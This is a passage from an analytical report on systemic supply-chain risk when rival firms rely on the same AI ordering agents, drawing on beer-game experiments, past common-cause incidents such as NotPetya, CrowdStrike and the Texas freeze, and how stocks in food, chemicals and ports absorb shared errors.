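|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
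| 3 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The retailer's orders varied about equally in both runs, but the supplier's production varied up to 17 times as much in one run as in the other. Amar attributes this to the chain amplifying small differences in early decisions. Three demand sequences were too few to establish how the fire affected this model, because a second run could reverse the conclusion.

Some of the swings came from ordering in batches. In one typical game, Luna's retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although customers bought about 12 each period and frequent small orders carried no extra charge. If many retailers did this at different times, their supplier would see fairly steady demand, but their large orders and pauses might coincide if they all started with the same stock, for example after a holiday.

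In Amar's first round of games, the software recorded an order of zero when a model failed to return a usable answer. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 decisions and 8 of Luna's. The fault resembles the hypothetical one that stopped forty grocers' milk orders.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, measured the variation over more runs. They had each of three models play the same 25-week beer game 30 times:

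| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Some games were very expensive, even though GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 33% less than those of student teams and Qwen's averaged 77% less. The differences between runs grew over time and were larger closer to the factory. They appeared even when customers bought exactly four crates every week, so changes in demand can't explain them.

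Long and colleagues tried to make Qwen more consistent by asking for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but the runs still differed widely. They blame systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting stock already on its way. Errors that were the same every time would make the runs alike, but the researchers' mathematical analysis suggests that voting leaves small differences between runs, which the supply chain then enlarges.

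Two other remedies worked better. A cap on each agent's total spending, set at twice total customer demand, cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the variation between runs from 26% to 12% of the average. Training Qwen on simulated games, with feedback that drew on all four firms' results, cut its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the variation to 13%. Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone gave worse results than no training. In real supply chains, independent firms may be unwilling to share the cost data that the combined feedback requires.

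### Which errors cancel out

Firms that use the same model can therefore place different orders. The effect on a supplier depends on how much of each customer's error is random and how much tends to go in the same direction in a given situation.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model orders five units too many on average after a storm warning, and its orders vary randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 20 units. If the random variations are independent across firms, the average excess in the firms' combined orders grows in proportion to the number of firms, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

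| Firms using the model | Excess orders from the lean | Standard deviation of the random part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 63 |
| 100 | 500 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 632 |

For a single firm, the random variation is four times as large as the lean, but for a supplier with 1,000 such customers, the lean is about eight times as large as the random variation. The supplier could see the effect on the first morning. The firm might not notice it, because it would need about 64 test runs before a lean of five units stood two standard errors above zero.

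The experiments show both kinds of error. Amar's reruns and the 30 repeated games show large random variation. In the typhoon experiment, the Opus, Sonnet and Sol chains ordered more than the benchmark on every one of the ten demand sequences, which would be very unlikely if their extra orders were only random. This lean appeared in response to a particular kind of news, so the orders of two firms that used Opus might look almost unrelated for most of the year, and then both firms might over-order when a storm approached.

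The random errors would no longer cancel out if a software vendor stored a model's answer and reused it for every customer who asked the same question. Setting a model to always give its most likely answer could have a similar effect.

Making an agent more consistent helps the firm that owns it. But if 100 firms buying from the same supplier adopted a model whose training had removed most of the random variation in its orders, their remaining errors would be more alike. Their total error would still shrink if training also reduced the model's systematic bias, as the lower costs in Long and colleagues' experiment suggest it can.

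### The missing experiment

None of these experiments had rival firms using the same model to decide how much to order from one supplier whose goods were scarce. Most had a single firm at each stage. The 2025 paper *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* puts rivals at the same stage, but they compete as sellers. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, shippers competed for hauliers but couldn't inflate their orders.

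Theory suggests that scarcity would change how much firms order. *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) analyses a supplier that rations its stock in proportion to orders, so a customer who orders more receives more. A firm's best order is then the amount it needs divided by the fraction of its order it expects to receive, up to its capacity.

Suppose ten shops each need 100 crates and the dairy has only 800. If they all order 100, each receives 80. A shop that expects to receive 80% of its next order will ask for 125. If all ten do this, they still receive 80 crates each, which is only 64% of what they ordered, so next time they each ask for 156. The dairy then has orders for about 1,560 crates from shops that need 1,000. According to the paper, honest ordering is stable only if no firm with capacity to spare buys from a supplier that is rationing.

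This spiral of inflated orders can happen with any competent buyers, whether or not they share a model. A shared model might make it worse if every agent inflated its order on the same morning, or prevent it if the agents all tended to order only what they needed. Random differences between their orders might also slow the spiral, or start it by leaving one shop with an unexpectedly small delivery.

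A direct test would give ten or more rival buyers a supplier that couldn't meet all their needs, and let them choose their own order quantities. Researchers would run the same shortage with all buyers using the same model, with buyers using different models, with an order-up-to policy, and with people. They would need many repeats to distinguish a systematic tendency from random variation, and some runs in which every buyer received the same warning. They would also need to record what each buyer needed as well as what it ordered, to distinguish shared errors from cases where buyers were right to order alike.

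## Past shocks, sorted by what the firms had in common

Rival firms failed together long before any of them used a foundation model. Some ran the same software, some depended on the same factory or port, and some acted on the same forecast. These episodes provide data on real losses and recovery times, which simulations can't. But they are only analogies, because no foundation model is known to have placed a bad order in any of them.

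### The same software or service

| Incident | What the firms shared | Time to recover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | An accounting program | About 10 days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its computers | $250–300 million for Maersk |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security software | 78 minutes to withdraw a faulty update, about 10 days to restore 99% of computers | About $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft |
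| Blue Yonder, November 2024 | Planning and warehouse software | Days for some customers, weeks for others | Unknown |
| UNFI, June 2025 | A food wholesaler | About three weeks | $350–400 million in sales |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A gateway to language models | Six days until a clean new version | Unknown |

The CrowdStrike loss is an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix. The other losses are the companies' own figures.

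NotPetya was destructive malware that attackers hid in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax and accounting program widely used in Ukraine. It spread through company networks around the world. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) describes how the malware stopped 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals and left lorries queuing at the gates. Maersk had about 150 servers that held copies of the same network records, each a backup for the others. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. The backups failed together because they were connected and ran the same software.

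Customers of the infected companies lost even more. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) estimates that losses spreading along supply chains made the total fall in profits four times as large as the initial one. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. The malware was a common cause for the firms it infected, and their missed deliveries then started a cascade.

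The CrowdStrike failure was an accident. The company sent its customers' Windows computers an update that referred to a 21st input value, but the program already on those computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and other large organisations, and staff often had to repair them one at a time. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while rival airlines with the same fault recovered sooner.

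A model provider that updates every customer's model at once could spread a mistake just as quickly, and a bad order is harder to notice than a crashed computer.

The attack on Blue Yonder, a vendor of planning software, did not involve the company's AI. Ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays, disrupted the computers on which Blue Yonder ran software for some of its customers. The British supermarket chain Morrisons switched to a backup process and said that deliveries to its shops had suffered. Starbucks managers in North America recorded employees' hours by hand. Blue Yonder said it had seen no suspicious activity in its separate public cloud service, so the attack could disrupt some of its customers without affecting others.

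United Natural Foods (UNFI), a major supplier to Whole Foods, shut down its own systems after it discovered intruders. It lost sales worth four to five days of normal business. The shops that ran short were all vulnerable because they relied on UNFI, whether or not they shared any software with it or with each other.

### A compromised gateway

The LiteLLM compromise is the incident closest to the shared layers beneath an ordering agent. LiteLLM is a gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of language models. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company that maintains it, describe the attack in *Security Townhall Updates*. Attackers had tampered with a copy of Trivy, the security scanner the LiteLLM team used to check new versions. When the scanner ran, it had access to the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers stole these and released two malicious versions on 24 March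 2026.

The malicious code stole passwords and other secrets from computers that installed it, and could spread to the server clusters where companies run their applications, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch was the first to report the problem to PyPI, the public library that distributed the software.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, or almost three hours. LiteLLM released a clean new version on 30 March, according to its *Security Update* (2026). Dholakia and Jaff found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions, so a firm that had kept an older version was probably safe.

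A gateway lets a firm switch easily to another model when a provider fails, but it also gives users of rival models the same weakness. A grocer that used Claude and a grocer that used GPT could both have lost their passwords on the same morning. The three accounts describe stolen secrets, not altered forecasts or orders, so the case shows how an attacker could reach many firms but gives little evidence of how much damage that would do to supplies.

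### Three chatbots down at once

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped working for some users at the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reports that outages were common, but that it was unusual for all three to go down together. OpenAI's status page confirms elevated errors in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool.

| Service | When it failed (UTC) | Provider's explanation |
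|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | An infrastructure problem |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 to 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |
| Grok | For 3 hours and 37 minutes | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |

The Claude times come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates. The explanations and the ChatGPT times come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and the length of the Grok outage comes from eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Some people also reported trouble with Gemini, but Google had not confirmed a widespread fault.

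The providers gave three different explanations, and no provider has confirmed a common cause. Claude's trouble began more than an hour before ChatGPT's. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the outage at the Memphis data centre, so other companies also depended on that site.

Whether such an overlap is suspicious depends on when one assumes ordinary outages happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three providers each have one three-hour outage a week. If the outages start at random times, all three will overlap about once in 20 years. If they happen only in the 40 busiest hours of the week, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, all three will overlap every year or two without any common cause.

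Switching to another Anthropic model would have helped little at first, because the fault affected Claude Mythos and Fable 5.1, their 5.0 versions, and three versions of Claude Opus. By 15:25, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems.

An outage at OpenAI on 21 November 2026 had a clearer cause. According to the company's explanation, as summarised by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests*, routine maintenance on a database made both of its read replicas, the copies that answer requests for data, fail at once. OpenAI's login system relied on them. At the peak, 75% of requests failed, including those from other companies' software. As at Maersk, a single event disabled copies that should have backed each other up.

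Both outages were short compared with the time it takes to deliver most goods. A firm that reorders weekly could wait four hours and lose nothing, unlike a dairy whose customers order every morning.

### The same supplier or place

Firms with entirely different software can still stop at the same time if they need the same part. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, carmakers on several continents ran short of Xirallic, a pigment that gives car paint a sparkle. The German chemical company Merck made it in a single plant, at Onahama in north-eastern Japan. Ford told its dealers to stop ordering some vehicles in "tuxedo black". The plant restarted about two months after the earthquake.

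In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) used records of which firms bought from which to trace the effects of the 2011 earthquake through Japan's economy. Firms with a supplier in the disaster area had sales growth three to four percentage points lower over the following year than similar firms without one. Growth was about three points lower for firms with a customer in the area, because orders fell. Smaller losses spread to suppliers' suppliers and customers' customers. The region produced less than 5% of Japan's output, but the researchers estimate that the disaster cut national growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year.

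*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) covers natural disasters in the United States over about 30 years. For every dollar of sales that a supplier hit by a disaster lost, its customers lost about $2.40. The losses were concentrated among customers that bought specialised goods, which are hard to replace. The customers' other suppliers lost sales too, because a factory that can't get one part makes fewer products and so needs fewer of the other parts.

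These two studies are the best evidence that a shock at one firm can grow as it spreads, but both concern physical shortages. If a shared model placed bad orders, most factories would be undamaged and could correct their production, so the losses might be smaller.

Buying from several suppliers doesn't help if they are all in the same place. In February 2021, a severe freeze in Texas cut electricity and burst pipes at chemical plants along the Gulf coast. At the worst point, about three-quarters of US capacity for making ethylene was shut down. Ethylene is the raw material for polyethylene, the plastic in many milk bottles. A bottle maker with three polyethylene suppliers could have found all three shut down at once. The cold lasted about a week, but plants took weeks to restart and buyers were short of some plastics for months.

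A price rise can also be a common cause of failure. In September 2021, the fertiliser company CF Industries stopped both of its British plants because natural gas had become too expensive. The plants also produced about 60% of Britain's commercial carbon dioxide, which slaughterhouses use to stun animals and food companies use in packaging and fizzy drinks. Each plant might have covered for a breakdown at the other, but both depended on gas. Within a week, the government agreed to help pay to restart one of them.

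### Three days of typhoon, two months of queues

In August 2026, Typhoon Dolphin closed two of the world's busiest ports, Shanghai and Ningbo-Zhoushan. *Typhoon Dolphin Hits Japan's Okinawa, China Shuts ports Ahead Of Landfall* (Sugiyama and Baptista, 2026) reported that ships had cleared Shanghai's Yangshan port by late 7 August. The first large container ship after the storm berthed at Ningbo-Zhoushan on the evening of 10 August, according to *台风“白海豚”过境后 宁波舟山港生产作业有序恢复* (Wei, 2026).

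*200艘船在外锚地等待靠泊，实探上海港* (Zhang, 2026) describes a visit to Shanghai's docks a few days later. The ports had stopped for about 70 hours, and more than 400,000 standard containers had piled up. About 200 ships were waiting outside Shanghai, and the longest wait for a berth had reached 12 days. Some shipping lines skipped the port. One freight agent was expecting a ship on 21 September that should have arrived on 26 July. An earlier typhoon had disrupted Shanghai for about four days in July, and the port had not cleared that backlog when Dolphin arrived.

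Shan and Hong (2026) reported in *告别“积压”！集装箱码头，“恢复”船到港即靠泊* that average waits at Ningbo-Zhoushan had returned to their normal level of about a day by 9 October. A third typhoon had added to the delay, so Dolphin alone did not cause the two months of queues.

Ports recover slowly from closures because they have little spare capacity. In September, Ningbo-Zhoushan raised its daily volume from 130,000 to 142,000 containers, an increase of about 9%. As a rough illustration, a port with 9% spare capacity needs 11 days to clear the backlog from each day of closure, or about a month for a 70-hour closure.

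The benchmark stocking rule in Joo and colleagues' typhoon experiment covered only the days of closure. After Dolphin, an importer would also have needed stock for the queue, which lasted far longer than the closure.

The reopening also brought congestion on land. About 30,000 lorries headed for Shanghai's docks on 11 August, and a yard manager told Zhang that traffic was jammed until four the next morning. The congestion had begun to ease by the next day. Hauliers could all head for the docks at once without sharing a model because they were waiting for the same reopening.

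### Why shocks to hubs do not average out

*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) showed why independent shocks to individual firms can still affect the whole economy. Economists once had good reason to expect such shocks to cancel out, since among thousands of firms, one firm's bad month should coincide with another's good month.

Give each firm a weight that measures how much total output changes when that firm's output changes, including the effects on its customers and their customers. The weights add up to 1 in this simplified version. If every firm's output has the same standard deviation σ, then:

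standard deviation of the total = σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The next table uses invented numbers with σ = 10%. In the last column, one firm has a weight of 20% and the others share the remaining 80% equally.

| Number of firms | Standard deviation of total output, equal weights | Standard deviation of total output, one hub |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Adding firms makes an economy steadier when all the firms are equally important, but barely helps when many of them depend on one hub. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how uneven the links between US industries are. If those industries were equally connected, dividing the economy into 100 times as many industries would cut its fluctuations to a tenth of their original size. With the unevenness they found, it would cut them to about half at best.

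This limit resembles the risk floor, but it arises even when firms' errors are independent, because so many firms depend on the hub. A model provider could create both problems, but the researchers measured purchases of goods and services between industries, and nobody has estimated the weight of a model provider in a food or chemical supply chain.

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) found a more abrupt danger in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*. In their model, a firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. A supplier is useful only if the relationship with it works, which has probability x, and if it can get its own inputs. If r is the share of firms that can produce, the chance that one supplier delivers is x × r. The firm fails to get an input only if all n suppliers fail, and it needs every input, so:

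r = (1 − (1 − x × r)ⁿ)ᵐ

Take a firm that needs five inputs and has four possible suppliers for each. Solving the equation gives:

| Chance that each relationship works (x) | Share of firms that can produce (r) |
|---|---|
| 75% | 97% |
| 70% | 93% |
| 68% | 86% |
| 67% | 0% |

Just above the threshold, production looks healthy, but a fall of one percentage point in the reliability of every relationship stops it altogether, because each failure makes others more likely. A fault in a widely used model could lower reliability everywhere at once, for instance by making agents miss delivery deadlines.

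Real supply chains are unlikely to collapse this completely. The model assumes that production has very many stages and that firms hold no stock. But it explains why having several suppliers for each input may not be enough, and why a small shared fault can do more damage than a large local one.

### The same forecast: carmakers and their chips

Carmakers made a similar mistake together in 2020. US sales of cars and light trucks roughly halved when the pandemic began, and carmakers around the world cancelled orders for computer chips. Chipmakers gave the freed capacity to makers of laptops and games consoles, which were selling well. Car sales then recovered much faster than the industry had expected, but making a chip can take up to 26 weeks. A carmaker that cancelled in April and reordered in October might not receive its chips until the following April.

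The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would cost carmakers 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue that year. The cancellations weren't the only cause. The Texas freeze also shut chip factories in Austin, a fire damaged an important Japanese plant in March 2021, and demand for electronics stayed high.

Each carmaker had a sensible reason to cut its orders while its showrooms were closed. But carmakers wrongly assumed a slow recovery, and the mistake did damage because rivals made it too and needed the same few chipmakers. They had no shared model, but they saw the same collapse in sales and followed similar rules for keeping stocks low.

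In response to the 2011 earthquake, Toyota required suppliers to keep two to six months' worth of chips. It kept its factories running in early 2021 while rivals stopped production, although it also cut planned output by 40% that September. Its advantage came from its stock policy rather than a better sales forecast, so a rule that only required firms to use different forecasting models could have missed what protected Toyota.

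The shortage also encouraged over-ordering, as rationing can. Chipmakers suspected that some customers were ordering more than they needed. Yet a US Department of Commerce survey found that the median buyer's stock of important chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

### The same strategy: the quantitative funds of August 2007

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, studied investment funds that chose shares by computer. These funds bought shares their programs expected to do well and bet against those expected to do badly, so that the effects of market-wide rises and falls would largely cancel out. Several suddenly lost large amounts in the second week of August 2007.

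The funds' trades were secret, so Khandani and Lo used public share prices to simulate a simple strategy of the same type. The strategy bought shares that had recently done worse than average and sold those that had done better. It lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August and gained 5.92% on 10 August. Funds that had borrowed to enlarge their bets would have lost several times as much.

Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere:

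1. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that it had bought, and it raised the prices of shares that it had bet against by buying them back.
2. Other funds held similar shares, so they lost money too.
3. Some of them reduced their positions to limit their losses or repay lenders.
4. Those trades moved prices further in the same direction.

They call this the unwind hypothesis. The rapid rebound supports it, because prices would have stayed at their new levels if the companies had changed in value. But the hypothesis is inferred from prices, not from the funds' own records.

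The funds had separate programs and kept them secret from each other, but they made similar choices because they had studied the same historical data and much of the same research. Different foundation models could make similar choices for the same reason. The funds' strategies had also worked well for years, so their past results gave little warning that they could all lose together.

### How far the comparison with finance goes

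An investment fund can sell its shares in seconds, but an importer's goods may spend weeks at sea. If fifty importers place the same mistaken order on Monday, someone may notice on Tuesday and cancel the orders before the goods leave the factory. Simulated trading agents had no such time to catch a mistake. Once the goods have sailed, however, a correction can arrive too late. The funds' losses and much of the recovery took place within a week, while carmakers were still short of chips more than a year after they cancelled their orders.

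Supply chains also differ from the funds in that they hold inventory. A warehouse with two weeks of flour can absorb several days of bad orders without any customer noticing, but a share price moves as soon as people trade. The funds had also borrowed heavily, and a lender can demand its money back when prices fall. A grocer with too much pasta can usually keep it and order less next month, though extra fresh milk is wasted.

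Financial authorities can sometimes stop a panic by lending. On 10 August 2007, the US Federal Reserve supplied $38 billion to the banking system, although it was targeting the market for loans between banks, not the quantitative funds. No institution can make missing chips or ethylene as quickly as a central bank can create money. A government can release stored goods or pay a factory to restart, as Britain did for carbon dioxide. Britain's payment worked quickly because the plant was undamaged and had stopped only because of the price of gas.

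## How much shared error food, chemicals and logistics can absorb

A shared ordering mistake does little harm if stocks last until someone corrects it. Four questions help to show how much time a sector has:

- How long do stocks last?
- How quickly can producers change their output?
- What can buyers use instead?
- Who notices a wrong plan first?

Comparisons between the sectors are rough because the official evidence on food comes from Britain, the evidence on chemicals comes from the United States, and the port statistics are worldwide. All of this evidence describes physical limits rather than mistakes by foundation models.

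### Food has little stock but many substitutes

British food shops keep little or no stock on site, according to *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), a review by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. Manufacturers hold some, and so does the cold chain, the refrigerated warehouses and lorries that handle about half of Britain's food. Some businesses have begun to keep extra stock in case of disruption, but the *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024*, from Defra, the government's food department, notes that there are no good data on how many, and that the approach doesn't suit perishable goods.

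The last buffer is the food people keep at home. In a survey cited in the National Audit Office's *Government must engage more with households, communities and industry*, 66% of respondents said they had enough food to last about three days without cooking or refrigeration.

Farmers can't quickly make up for a bad plan. When energy prices rose in 2022, many British growers who heated their greenhouses planted later or planted less. Each had a good reason, but together they caused a large shortfall in vegetables, just as bad weather reduced harvests in Spain and North Africa. In early 2023 some supermarkets limited how many tomatoes and peppers each customer could buy. A shared planning model that advised all the growers to cut back could have had the same effect.

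The sector's main protection is that buyers can switch suppliers or products. The National Audit Office found that businesses kept food available through the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and several cyberattacks partly by doing this. Britain's imports of sunflower oil, for example, fell from an average of about 300,000 tonnes a year to 224,000 in 2023. Food manufacturers switched to other oils, such as rapeseed, after regulators quickly assessed the risk of allergic reactions.

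Other inputs are much harder to replace. British law requires millers to add calcium carbonate to most non-wholemeal flour, and all of it comes from one quarry in France. Defra reports that some larger mills receive one or two tanker loads a week and have little room to store more. If the mills' ordering agents all misread the same strike notice and skipped a delivery, some mills might run out within days. Carbon dioxide also has few alternatives, and its suppliers often own the delivery equipment, so customers can't easily switch suppliers.

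British grocery retailing is also concentrated, with the four largest chains holding about two-thirds of the market. If those four used the same ordering model, one fault could affect most of the country's grocery shopping, even if every smaller chain used a different one.

### Ten chains and one wholesaler

In this invented example, ten supermarket chains buy from one wholesaler. Each chain that underestimates demand needs 15 more units a day than it ordered. The wholesaler can supply 50 extra units a day and has a reserve of 300 units.

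| Chains that make the mistake | Extra units needed per day | Share covered by the 50 spare units | How long the reserve covers the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 100% | Not needed |
| 3 | 45 | 100% | Not needed |
| 4 | 60 | 83% | 30 days |
| 10 | 150 | 33% | 3 days |

The wholesaler can easily cover one chain's mistake. If all ten chains make the same mistake, its 50 spare units cover only a third of the extra demand, and the reserve runs out in three days. Going from four chains to ten multiplies the extra demand by 2.5 but drains the reserve ten times as fast, because the spare units cover most of the extra demand from four chains. A chain that tested its model alone would miss this risk, because every extra order would arrive on time.

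Shop staff and customers would probably notice first, because they can see an empty shelf within hours. An agent that uses only sales data might treat the shortage as a fall in demand, since sales also fall when there is nothing left to buy. The government would take longer, because Defra updates its log of food supply issues every two weeks. Defra can call an industry forum together at short notice, but it told the National Audit Office that it lacks the power to direct businesses in an emergency.

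The most plausible shared error in food is that several chains' models underestimate demand for fresh products before a hot weekend or a holiday. Spare supplies at the wholesaler, staff who can change orders and customers who are willing to buy something else would limit the damage. There is good evidence that shops have little stock, but only indirect evidence, from tests of other kinds of forecast, that rival grocers' models would misjudge the same weekend. Britain's recent record suggests that such a shortage would be brief and affect only some products.

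### Chemical plants that can't slow down

Many chemical plants run day and night. They often have a minimum production rate, below which the process becomes unstable or inefficient. Operators change the rate gradually, because sudden changes in temperature or pressure can damage equipment or make the process unsafe.

Ordering too little can cause a shortage if it forces a plant to stop. Suppose a plant normally makes 100 tonnes a day and can't run below 60. Its customers all use the same model, which wrongly predicts a slump, and their combined orders fall to 40 tonnes a day. The plant slows to 60 and stores the other 20. If its tanks have room for 100 tonnes, they are full after five days and the plant has to stop. A four-day error would only leave the plant with extra stock, but after a six-day error, customers who want their usual 100 tonnes must wait for the plant to restart, which took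 weeks at some Texas plants after the 2021 freeze.

A planning error of this kind usually wastes money or product, while an error in process control could release toxic gas. A planning model decides how many tonnes a plant should make next week. A control system adjusts valves to keep temperature and pressure steady, and separate safety equipment stops the process if either goes outside safe limits. If a plan called for a faster increase in output than the process could safely manage, operators should refuse it, and customers would get a late delivery. That protection would be weaker if one model both wrote the plan and adjusted the controls. The experiments with ordering agents tested only planning, so they provide no evidence about control.

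### When one product depends on another

Most chlorine plants pass an electric current through salt water:

2NaCl + 2H₂O → Cl₂ + H₂ + 2NaOH

Making a tonne of chlorine also produces about 1.13 tonnes of sodium hydroxide (caustic soda). If all of a plant's sodium hydroxide buyers cut their orders by 30% and its storage tanks filled up, the plant would have to make 30% less chlorine too, even though its chlorine customers had ordered as usual.

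The US Environmental Protection Agency has studied 46 chemicals used to treat water or to make treatment chemicals. Its *Understanding Water Treatment Chemical Supply Chains and the Risk of Disruptions* (2023) describes several shortages that began in another product's market. Early in the pandemic, people bought less petrol, so refiners needed less ethanol to blend into it. Ethanol plants cut production and so produced less carbon dioxide, which waterworks use to control acidity. In the recession of 2007–2009, farmers bought less phosphate fertiliser, and waterworks ran short of the fluoride chemicals that fertiliser plants make as a by-product.

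A model used only to forecast ethanol demand could therefore cause a shortage of carbon dioxide, and waterworks that used a different model would still run short.

### How long chlorine lasts

Chlorine keeps for 6 to 12 months, according to the EPA's *Chlorine Supply Chain* (2022). Sodium hypochlorite, the disinfectant in household bleach, keeps for about a month, according to the EPA's *Sodium Hypochlorite Supply Chain* (2023). But actual stocks would run out long before the chemicals expired. In September 2022, US railways began refusing hazardous cargo because of a possible strike. The EPA estimates that chlorine shortages would probably have begun within ten days if the railways had not reached a deal with the unions.

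The United States had 49 chlorine plants in 2019. A few companies owned most of the plants, and a third were on the Gulf coast. Producers use about two-thirds of the chlorine themselves, mainly to make plastics and other chemicals, so only about 32% reaches the open market. Canada and Mexico, the main foreign sources, can supply little more than they already do.

The Texas freeze in 2021 temporarily cut chlorine production capacity by 28%. Equipment then failed at plants as far away as West Virginia and Washington state, and some producers closed plants for good. Waterworks in 12 states reported reduced deliveries of chlorine or sodium hypochlorite. Drinking-water suppliers warned that if they couldn't get enough, they would have to shut down or tell customers to boil their water.

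Over-ordering by other industries could have a similar effect. Water treatment uses about 27% of the chlorine on the open market. Suppose a shortage warning leads every other buyer to order 10% more, and suppliers fill those orders in full without increasing output. Water treatment would then lose chlorine equal to 7.3% of the market, or more than a quarter of what it normally uses.

When chlorine is short, producers can supply waterworks first, as they did in 2021. Water treatment uses only 9% of US chlorine, so a small cut to other users can cover a large shortfall at waterworks. This doesn't work for ferric chloride, which waterworks use to make dirt clump together so they can remove it. They already buy about 80% of it, which leaves little to divert from other users. Potassium permanganate, another treatment chemical, had only one US producer, and a fire stopped its production in 2023.

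Waterworks can sometimes use a substitute, but they may need approval. During the carbon dioxide shortage, some got permission from state regulators to use gas certified for food and drink. When hospitals needed more oxygen for Covid-19 patients in 2021, some waterworks that used oxygen to make ozone switched to disinfecting with chlorine. Such a switch helps little if chlorine is scarce too. An ordering agent that switched every waterworks to the same substitute could also move the shortage to that substitute.

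Operators at a chemical plant can see a tank filling or emptying, but customers may learn of a problem only when their supplier tells them it will deliver less than agreed. A national regulator would struggle to detect a shared surge in orders. The EPA notes that there are no national estimates of how much of each chemical the water sector uses in a year, and that published production figures are often several years old.

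### Twelve plants and one quiet month

Plants need regular maintenance, and planners prefer to close them when demand is low. This is harmless if the closures are spread out. In an invented example, twelve plants each make 10 units a day and close for one 30-day month each year. Customers need 105 units a day, and the industry starts the month with 300 units in storage.

| Plants closed in the same month | Output per day | Shortfall per day | How long storage lasts |
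|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | None | Not needed |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 60 days |
| 3 | 90 | 15 | 20 days |
| 4 | 80 | 25 | 12 days |
| 12 | 0 | 105 | Less than 3 days |

If every planner asks the same model for the best month, and the model bases its answer only on seasonal demand, it may give them all the same month. The advice would be sound for any one plant on its own, just as it would be sound to send a single container to the faster port.

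Giving the planners twelve unrelated models might not solve the problem. If each planner picked a month at random, three or more plants would close in the same month in about 69% of years, and three closures at once are enough to empty the storage. The planners need to know when the other plants will close, or someone has to allocate the months.

Something similar happened in Europe in 2018 without any shared model. Ammonia plants supplied about 45% of carbon dioxide, according to The Chemical Engineer's *CO2 shortage sparks concerns over food and drinks supplies*. Their main business was fertiliser, and demand for it peaked in winter, so they usually closed for maintenance between March and May. That year, low ammonia prices and expensive natural gas led some to stay closed longer, and technical faults forced others to stop again soon after restarting. Several bioethanol plants, another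 source of the gas, had also closed for planned maintenance (Kessler, 2018, *A CO2 Shortage Is Threatening the Beer and Meat Supply*).

Hot weather then increased demand for cold drinks. Food Manufacture's *CO2 shortage ‘could happen again’* (2019) adds that important British ammonia plants broke down at the same time, and that supplies did not return to normal until mid-July. Stopping fertiliser production in spring was sensible, but it ran down carbon dioxide supplies at a bad time. A shared model could make such overlaps worse by steering every plant towards shutting down in the same few weeks. It could also reduce them if producers gave it each other's shutdown dates and told it to account for the carbon dioxide they produce as a by-product.

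Two shared errors are plausible in chemicals: firms could schedule maintenance at the same time, which has happened before, or rush to order after news of a shortage. Storage tanks, limits in supply contracts and priority for essential users would help to contain a rush. The simulated medicine buyer and most of the models in the typhoon experiment stocked up after warnings, but no known experiment has tested language models that order chemicals. There is strong evidence that the sector is fragile, but only weak evidence that shared models would expose that fragility.

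### How ports recover

Transport firms can't store their product. They can't use Monday's empty lorry space on Tuesday, so only spare capacity and customers' ability to wait can absorb a surge.

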